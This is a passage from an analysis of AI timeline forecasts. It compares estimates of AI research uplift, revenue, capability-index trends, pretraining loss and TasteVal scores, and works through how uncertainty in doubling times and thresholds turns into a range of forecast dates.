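With Kokotajlo's medians, uplift reaches 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20, then 20x in May 2028.

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of just under two months each. At that pace, Kokotajlo's 2x would become 20x in eight months, or April 2027. Starting from the survey's 4x in spring 2026 would have put the AC in September 2026. That date is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agents finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them that year.

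Lifland and colleagues lengthened the two months to 3.5. Staff had reported the 4x for Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's capability index. The project therefore dated the result to when the trend would have reached that model's score, which in effect stretches seven months to about a year. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought growth was slower.

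The table gives the wait until 20x, in months.

| Uplift today | Doubling in 5 months | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in just under 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 | 31 | 17 |
| 1.7x | 24 | 17 | 9 |
| 2x | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| 4x | 13 | 9 | 5 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and 1.7x is Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI R&D labour. The top row shows a drawback of subtracting one from the speed-up before counting doublings. Going from 1.04x to 2x takes 4.6 doublings, more than going from 2x to 20x, although an engineer could hardly notice the first of them, from 1.04x to 1.08x.

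The growth rate also depends on which surveys a forecaster compares. In November 2025, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x in an Anthropic survey on Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in a LessWrong post by wunan. In February 2026, 16 staff members using Claude Opus 4.6 also gave a median of 2x. By these medians, uplift didn't grow for three months and then doubled within about two months.

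Exaggeration by a constant factor, such as staff always reporting twice the true value of uplift minus one, doesn't change the estimated doubling time. But if the exaggeration grew, and uplift really rose from 1.25x to 2x, then uplift minus one doubled twice in the seven months instead of 3.6 times, or once every 3.5 months, even without the correction for Mythos Preview.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

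Revenue is a harder number than a survey answer, but it measures coding ability only indirectly. Lifland and colleagues fit an exponential curve to the leading developer's annualised revenue as a function of its ECI score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guess what revenue a company would have on reaching the AC, which gives the distance left:

ECI points to go = 15 × log10(revenue at AC / revenue today)

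If the AC corresponds to 30 times today's revenue, it is 22 ECI points away, or 18 months at 15 points a year. Because the curve depends on ECI rather than on the date, the model can account for slower data-centre construction or for AI speeding up research.

A company's revenue can grow without its AI becoming more capable, for example if it uses a larger share of its computing power to serve customers or raises its profit margin on each request. If it doubled its revenue that way, the AC would seem 4.5 ECI points closer, which is more than three months of progress. Revenue can also understate progress, since competition from open-source models may keep prices below what the AI is worth.

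Measured revenue growth also depends on which companies are counted. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Lifland and colleagues expect Anthropic's growth to slow and use 5–7x a year as their median for the current rate.

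The next table shows how the guess about revenue at the AC combines with the growth rate. The multiples are illustrative.

| Revenue at AC, relative to today | Growth of 3.5x a year | Growth of 6x a year | Growth of 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 22 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 30 times | 33 months | 23 months | 18 months |
| 100 times | 44 months | 31 months | 24 months |

The definition of the AC doesn't include sales, so a forecaster has little basis for choosing a row. A company might use an AC internally for months before selling it, or earn very large revenue from AI that still needs human engineers.

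### What METR's trials found

The evidence for low uplift comes from METR's randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is an uplift of 0.84x, so uplift minus one was negative and the exponential method couldn't have started from this result.

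*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. These are uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x, the source of Kokotajlo's lower bound. The intervals for both estimates extend to a 9% slowdown.

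METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI cuts eight tasks from ten hours each to nine, and two tasks from 20 hours each to two. The speed-up over all ten tasks is 1.58x, but if the developer withholds the two 20-hour tasks, the trial measures only 1.11x. We don't know how much METR's developers withheld. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), deliberately biased its estimate upwards to allow for selection and still found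 a speed-up of only 20%.

Another problem was that some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so their hours no longer went to a single task.

METR has since tried a design in which no participant has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

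This ratio compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.2x on this task, Fable 5 gave 2.2x, and uplift minus one doubled two and a half times. If Opus 4.6 gave 2x, Fable 5 gave 3.6x, and uplift minus one doubled only 1.4 times. The pilot also used a single task whose result is easy to measure.

### What staff surveys measure

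Surveys avoid the selection problem because nobody has to work without AI, but respondents have to imagine doing so. METR (2026) distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people used to do, the time it saves on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. These three measures differ because people switch to tasks that AI makes faster.

In METR's example, an engineer writes documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour. In a ten-hour period, the engineer used to produce five documents and one code change, and now produces five of each. The old tasks would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 1.67x. The new tasks would have taken 30 hours without it, an uplift of 3x. If the value of the work is the square root of documents times code changes, that value rises 2.24-fold. An engineer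 asked how long the current work would have taken without AI would correctly answer 30 hours, which implies the 3x uplift. Using 3x instead of 1.67x moves the forecast date for the AC eight months earlier at Kokotajlo's doubling time.

In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported a 3x increase in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in value, depending on the question. On one of the value questions, the medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. Uplift minus one rose from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling about every seven months, while the forecast implies that the next doubling would take about 20 months. At seven months per doubling, the uplift in value would go from 2x to 20x in two and a half years.

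Even the value figures may be too high. METR checked the published work of two people who had reported gains of at least tenfold and concluded that both had overstated them. METR's staff, who know about the 40-point error in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Most respondents work outside the leading AI companies, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Anthropic's surveys are smaller, with fewer than 20 people for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and 130 for Mythos Preview. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the 16-person Opus 4.6 survey, which Anthropic used to argue that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%". Anthropic told staff in the opening line that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and asked in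 a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. These flaws would make AI look less capable, whereas the productivity estimates are probably too high. METR recommends using larger samples and neutral wording, and asking managers rather than individual engineers about value.

### Coding, research labour and research progress

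In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The same month, the company's staff reported a 2x speed-up. Both figures can be right, because coding is only part of research labour, and labour is only one input to research progress.

Kwa (2026) works through the conversion for Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, the output of a researcher then rises by

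8^0.5 = 2.8x

Progress also depends on computing power. Using an estimate from Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, Kwa gets

2.8^0.55 = 1.8x

The uplift for the same company in the same quarter is therefore 8x, 2.8x or 1.8x, depending on the measure. A forecaster who used 8x in the three-parameter method would conclude that the AC is only seven months away.

Kwa's 2.8x estimate of researcher uplift hardly depends on whether coding can substitute for other research work, staying between 2.75x and 2.91x. But the project extrapolates coding uplift, which ranges from 4.8x to 23x under Kwa's method. If coding substitutes well, researchers code nearly all day and need to be only 4.8 times as fast. If it substitutes poorly, they move their time to the other work and must code 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code in fewer hours, which is already past Kokotajlo's threshold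 for the AC.

Counting lines of code probably exaggerates all of these numbers. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa gets a researcher uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x after correcting for the middle of that range and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

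How much researcher uplift speeds up progress is just as contentious. With Kwa's exponent, doubling the pace of progress takes a researcher uplift of 3.5x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimates about 5x and thinks the AI Futures Model implies about 8x. Anthropic said it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x by the staff survey's measure. Greenblatt finds that very hard to believe, and estimated the true labour uplift at about 1.55x, with 1.75x for engineering. Believing the survey's 4x figure would have cut Greenblatt's median wait for an AC from four years to 1.3 years.

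Lifland and colleagues warned in November 2026 that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With Kwa's exponent, employees would have to be 2.6 times as productive to speed up overall progress that much.

### Why three similar dates are weak confirmation

In August, Kokotajlo found that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the AC. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the dates, and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. A comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario gave similar dates. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. The AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

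The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs to each method. Someone who already expects an AC around 2028 will tend to find a revenue threshold or doubling time reasonable if it fits that date, even without doing the calculation. Such a bias could shift the forecast by months. Tripling the guessed revenue at the AC delays the date by six to seven months if revenue grows 6–10x a year, and shortening the uplift doubling time from five months to 3.5 brings it forward by six months. The project acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

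The methods also use the same simulation in the full model. Each unit only sets how much effective compute the AC requires, and the simulation determines when AI reaches that level. If simulated compute grows too fast, all three dates will be too early. The comparison with *AI 2027* is calculated differently, but the same group wrote the scenario, and uplift was far behind the pace of the other measures. Lifland and colleagues say this is partly because they have since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start.

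The agreement does show that one forecaster's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other, but other forecasters have consistent beliefs that imply different dates. With the same model and choice of units, Kokotajlo's overall median for the AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

Less than three months later, the project used METR's evidence from Anthropic to estimate that AI was already making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

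## Whether progress sped up in 2026, measured in four units

The estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 is based on METR's assessment of the company, published on 5 November 2026. That autumn, OpenAI also published its record of pretraining loss, and a benchmark called TasteVal gave two scores for how well models design experiments. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic's capability index rose about twice as fast as before, OpenAI's loss fell seven times as fast, one TasteVal score improved almost five times as fast, and the other didn't speed up.

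### Anthropic's capability index

METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

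The main public evidence is Anthropic's index, AECI. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year earlier.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

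An invented example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose a company's best model scores 60% on a benchmark, 70% a year later and 85% the year after. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, each percentage point is an equal step in capability. The gains are 10 points and then 15, so progress sped up 1.5-fold. But if most tasks are of middling difficulty and a few are very hard, the last percentage points take more capability than the middle ones. On the logistic curve used for ECI, which is based on this second assumption, the same scores are gains of 0.44 units and then 0.89, so progress sped up twofold. The scores alone don't show which assumption is right, because nobody observes task difficulty directly.

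METR's estimate also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, the estimate of 1.9 is too high.

Mowshowitz notes, however, that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. With public models alone, a forecaster could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models make that harder to believe, though there could have been both a jump and a faster trend. When dprkay refitted the chart with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change in slope came ten weeks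 after the jump.

A jump in progress brings the forecast date forward only once, while a steeper slope shortens all of the remaining wait. The table shows how long Anthropic would need to make progress that would have taken four years at its earlier pace.

| Analysis | Speed-up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 25 months |
| Its 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 17 to 32 months |
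| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | 17 to 44 months |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 34 months |
| Jump at Mythos and a steeper slope | 1.63 | 29 months |

METR also used evidence other than AECI, but readers can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

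### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace, then without AI it would be progressing at 1.2 times that pace. AI therefore makes the company 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast, which agrees with the AI Futures Project's figure. If AI accounted for only 40% of the acceleration, it would make the company 1.25 times as fast.

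The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR attached substantial uncertainty to it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an explanation, but thought other non-AI causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

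nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI's own speed-up on ECI came in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same gain from the same method a year later.

If a new training method caused the speed-up, Anthropic's index should keep rising at its new, faster rate until the method stops producing gains. If AI's help caused it, the rate itself should keep increasing as models improve. A year of data since October 2025 is too little to distinguish a constant faster rate from an increasing one. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, which would favour an increasing rate.

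The exact size of the speed-up also matters for safety policy. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

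### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is always 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 4 here, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means better predictions.

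In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

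With natural logarithms, the earlier pace lowers perplexity by about 2% a year, and the recent pace lowers it by 14%. This is a large change in pretraining, but OpenAI's models didn't become more capable seven times as fast.

Pretraining is only part of how companies make models better. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that gap is about 18 months of progress. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

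The earlier pace was therefore close to zero, so dividing by it gives a large ratio. Suppose a company's index rises by 15 points a year, with 1 point coming from lower loss and 14 from everything else. If loss then falls seven times as fast, the index rises by 7 + 14 = 21 points a year, only 1.4 times as fast as before.

Loss also measures one token at a time, while useful work takes many tokens. If a task needs 1,000 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks. At 99.95%, it finishes 61%. A tiny gain per step therefore produces a big gain on long tasks and almost none on short ones. A model that learns to notice and repair its mistakes can improve as much without getting more accurate at each step.

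In a 5 December research note described by Techkoll, METR researchers suggested a similar explanation for why loss shows a break but ECI and METR's own index do not. (METR's latest doubling time for horizons, 3.6 months, is also no shorter than its January estimate for models since 2024.) The researchers propose that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and both indices let models use many tokens. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this skill before 2026 and more from pretraining since. The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

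If loss follows its usual power law in compute, a sevenfold faster fall in loss means that effective compute for pretraining, counted in orders of magnitude, grew more than seven times as fast. Under that law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the loss that training can still remove. If that is 10%, a tenfold increase lowers a removable loss of 0.50 by 0.05, but a removable loss of 0.25 by only 0.025. The same drop in loss therefore takes a larger multiple of compute when loss is already lower.

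Whether the new pace will last depends on what caused it. gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. gw thinks METR should have discussed this explanation. If it is right, the average over the whole record is a better guide to future progress than the recent slope. By Cotra and Denain's lines, loss fell about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and about 0.12 in the following nine months. That averages just under 0.05 a year over four years, so the recent pace is a little over three times the average.

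Anthropic's figures fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

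Part of OpenAI's break could also be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. Suppose a file has a total loss of 60 and the old tokenizer cuts it into 100 tokens, for a loss of 0.60 per token. If a new tokenizer with longer tokens cuts it into 90, the loss per token rises to 0.67, although the model predicts the file just as well. If OpenAI didn't correct for such a change, its figures would understate progress in 2023 and 2024 and overstate the later speed-up.

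### Two scores from the same experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research taste, the skill that separates a Superhuman AI Researcher from an Automated Coder. Each model gets a research task, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models six attempts at each of eight tasks. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits and with the same AI coder. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

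Each attempt gets two scores. The performance multiplier compares final results on a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the expert's final score. A score of 1.5 means the model improved on the naive solution by 50% more than the expert did. The compute multiplier compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the compute multiplier is 2.

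| Measure | Before December 2025 | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | doubled every 14.0 months | doubled every 3.0 months |
| Performance multiplier | doubled every 14.6 months | doubled every 14.6 months |

The compute multiplier's recent doubling time has a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The researchers found no significant break in the performance multiplier and fitted one trend to the whole period.

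The scores can diverge because research has diminishing returns. An expert makes large gains in the first few hours and small ones at the end, so a slightly better final result can take many more hours. The next table uses an invented expert whose progress slows in this way. The model's final score doubles every 14.6 months, and its compute multiplier is the time the expert needs to match that score, divided by 40 hours.

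| Model's final score | Expert's time to match it | Compute multiplier | Time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 hours | 0.125 | |
| 0.64 | 10 hours | 0.25 | 10 months |
| 0.88 | 20 hours | 0.5 | 7 months |
| 1.00 | 40 hours | 1 | 3 months |

The final score grows at a constant rate, but the compute multiplier doubles in every row, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. Flattening of this kind could produce some of the acceleration in TasteVal. It is hard to say how much, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare older models with GPT-4 and newer ones with Claude Opus 5.0 before converting everything to the human scale. Newer models may also have actually become quicker at finding good experiments.

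The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, so it would match the expert's result in about 17 hours of chip time. The interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary enormously between tasks. At three months per doubling, the interval covers only about six months of progress.

Several of the benchmark's limitations mainly affect the level of the multiplier, not its doubling time. The tasks are small and easy to score, unlike much of the work at a leading AI company. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.5. Halving the multiplier sets progress back by one doubling, or three months. Both models lost a similar share, so the test provides no evidence that the doubling time would be different on messier problems, though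 four tasks and two models are a small sample.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and that skill may be improving more slowly. The models succeeded by tuning and combining known methods, and an AI judge found no genuinely new component in any of the 540 final submissions it examined. If further gains require new ideas, the three-month doubling may not last.

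### Putting TasteVal into the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model needs a rate at which research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore plotted the compute multiplier against ECI. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before December 2025 and every 4.6 points afterwards. Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points.

Replacing 8 with 4.6 moved the model's median date for artificial superintelligence (AI well beyond the best people at nearly every cognitive task) from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability of reaching it before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. The change mostly affects what happens after AI has automated coding. Better taste alone was enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last in 88% of the simulations, up from 51%.

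Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent rate continues, that it holds for large experiments at AI companies, and that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at designing experiments. The 95% interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so the data don't rule out Kokotajlo's original 8.

The choice between the performance multiplier and the compute multiplier matters more than this interval. If ECI rises by 15 points a year, a performance multiplier that doubles every 14.6 months doubles about every 18 points. A forecaster who put 18 into the model would get a later date than Kokotajlo's, whereas the compute multiplier gave an earlier date from the same experiments. The compute multiplier is the right score for this model, which treats taste as making experimental compute more productive. To predict how much better the results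 of a fixed 40-hour project will be next year, a forecaster should use the performance multiplier, which shows no acceleration.

### What "twice as fast" means

| Unit | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | 15 points a year | 29 points a year | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.022 a year | 0.156 a year | 7.1 |
| TasteVal compute multiplier | doubling in 14.0 months | doubling in 3.0 months | 4.7 |
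| TasteVal performance multiplier | doubling in 14.6 months | doubling in 14.6 months | 1 |

These figures don't contradict one another, even apart from the differences in companies and models. If one measure is a straight-line function of another, both speed up by the same factor. If the relation is curved, the factor changes:

speed-up in B = speed-up in A × (B gained per unit of A now / B gained per unit of A before)

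TasteVal's compute multiplier went from doubling every 15.7 ECI points to doubling every 4.6, so each point now brings 3.4 times as many doublings. The multiplier's growth over time sped up by a factor of 4.7. Dividing that by 3.4 leaves 1.4, which is how much faster ECI rose for these models. Most of the apparent acceleration in taste therefore comes from the increase in doublings per ECI point. Time horizons are a similarly uneven scale, since Nguyen and Fithian found that some tenfold increases are much easier than others.

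The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 had already varied by metric. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four metrics but not in an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible reason is that companies hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits.

One meaning of "twice as fast" doesn't depend on the scale. If a company takes six months to get from one model to a particular better one, and would have taken twelve without AI's help, AI has doubled its speed whether we measure the models in index points, hours or loss, because the start and finish are the same in both cases. The AI Futures Project's 1.7 is an estimate of this kind. Nobody can observe how long the company would have taken without AI, so the estimate depends on judgments like METR's 80%. METR's 1.9, by contrast, comes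 from comparing the recent stretch of the index with an earlier one, so it would change if a point near the top of the scale stood for more or less progress than a point lower down.

A forecaster can divide the remaining wait by a speed-up only if both are measured on the same scale and the wait doesn't already include the speed-up. Gaining 60 AECI points would take four years at the earlier pace and about two at the recent pace. Dividing the four years by the factor of seven from OpenAI's loss would give seven months, but that estimate has no basis because loss and AECI are different scales. Double-counting a speed-up is easier with time horizons. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes 25 months at METR's latest doubling time. Halving that to about 13 months because Anthropic has doubled its pace would count some of the acceleration twice, since METR measured the doubling time partly on models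 from 2026.

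## From uncertainty in the trend to uncertainty in the date

Most of the waits given so far have been single numbers, such as 25 months to go from a time horizon of 16 hours to one of 2,000 hours. But nobody knows the doubling time or the threshold exactly, so a forecast date needs a range.

### Combining the errors

With steady doubling, the wait is the number of doublings still needed, N, times the doubling time, D. If the errors in N and D are independent and fairly small, the variance of the wait (the square of its standard deviation) is approximately

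variance of wait = N² × variance of D + D² × variance of N

In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time D was 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours takes 6.97 doublings, so the wait is 913 days, or about 30 months. The ends of the interval give 746 and 1,122 days, or about 25 and 37 months.

This range treats the threshold as exactly 2,000 hours. A forecaster might instead be uncertain about the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8 in either direction. That is modest, because forecasters' thresholds range from one work-month to more than ten work-years. METR's interval for D corresponds to a standard deviation of 13.8 days.

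| Source of error | Calculation | Standard deviation of the wait | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6.97 × 13.8 days | 96 days | 19% |
| Threshold | 1.5 × 131 days | 197 days | 81% |
| Both | | 219 days | 100% |

The 95% range for the wait is now about 16 to 44 months. Even a perfect measurement of the doubling time would reduce the standard deviation only from 219 days to 197.

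The errors in the doubling time and the threshold may not be independent. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the threshold, both partly because of Claude Opus 4.6. If that model's results were misleading, both changes made the forecast date too early. A correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would raise the standard deviation of the date from 219 days to 258.

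An error in the current time horizon changes the forecast date less than an equal percentage error in the doubling time. Shortening the 16-hour horizon by 10% delays the date by 20 days, while lengthening the 131-day doubling time by 10% delays it by 91 days. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argues that METR's horizons are too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Correcting for this shifts the whole trend line but moves forecast dates by no more than about a year.

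However, the uncertainty in today's level is much larger than 10%. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.6 doublings, which would take 16 months at 131 days per doubling. METR has also found that its results depend more on choices of method as fewer tasks remain that the best models can't do.

### Choosing the fitting period

The published interval for D assumes a particular set of years. METR's other fits give quite different waits for the same 6.97 doublings.

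| Models included | Doubling time | Wait | Range from METR's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1,366 days | 1,129 to 1,554 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 913 days | 746 to 1,122 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 620 days | none published |

The first two ranges don't overlap, although the fits share most of their models. A forecaster who considered all three periods equally plausible would have a standard deviation of about 307 days from this choice alone. That is three times what METR's interval contributes, and more than the threshold contributes in the example above.

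### Why the late tail is longer

The wait is the number of doublings still needed divided by the number of doublings per year, so equal errors above and below the expected rate don't shift the date equally. Suppose a forecaster expects the horizon to double 2.8 times a year, give or take 1.2. At 4 doublings a year, the wait would be 30% shorter than at 2.8, and at 1.6 it would be 75% longer.

| Doublings per year | Wait for 6.97 doublings |
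|---|---|
| 4.0 | 21 months |
| 2.8 | 30 months |
| 1.6 | 52 months |

The faster speed makes the date 9 months earlier, and the slower one makes it 22 months later. If the three speeds are equally likely, the median wait is 30 months and the average is 34. The variance formula doesn't capture this skew because it measures only the width of the range.

The average can also be misleading. If a 30-month forecast is changed to include a 5% chance that growth slows to one doubling every ten years, the average wait rises by more than three years, while the median hardly changes. Medians and percentiles are therefore better summaries of a forecast date than averages.

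### What METR's intervals cover

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if researchers had collected a different sample. METR groups similar tasks into families, 79 of them in Time Horizon 1.1. It draws families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way. It then recalculates the horizons and the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated this process 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times as their interval.

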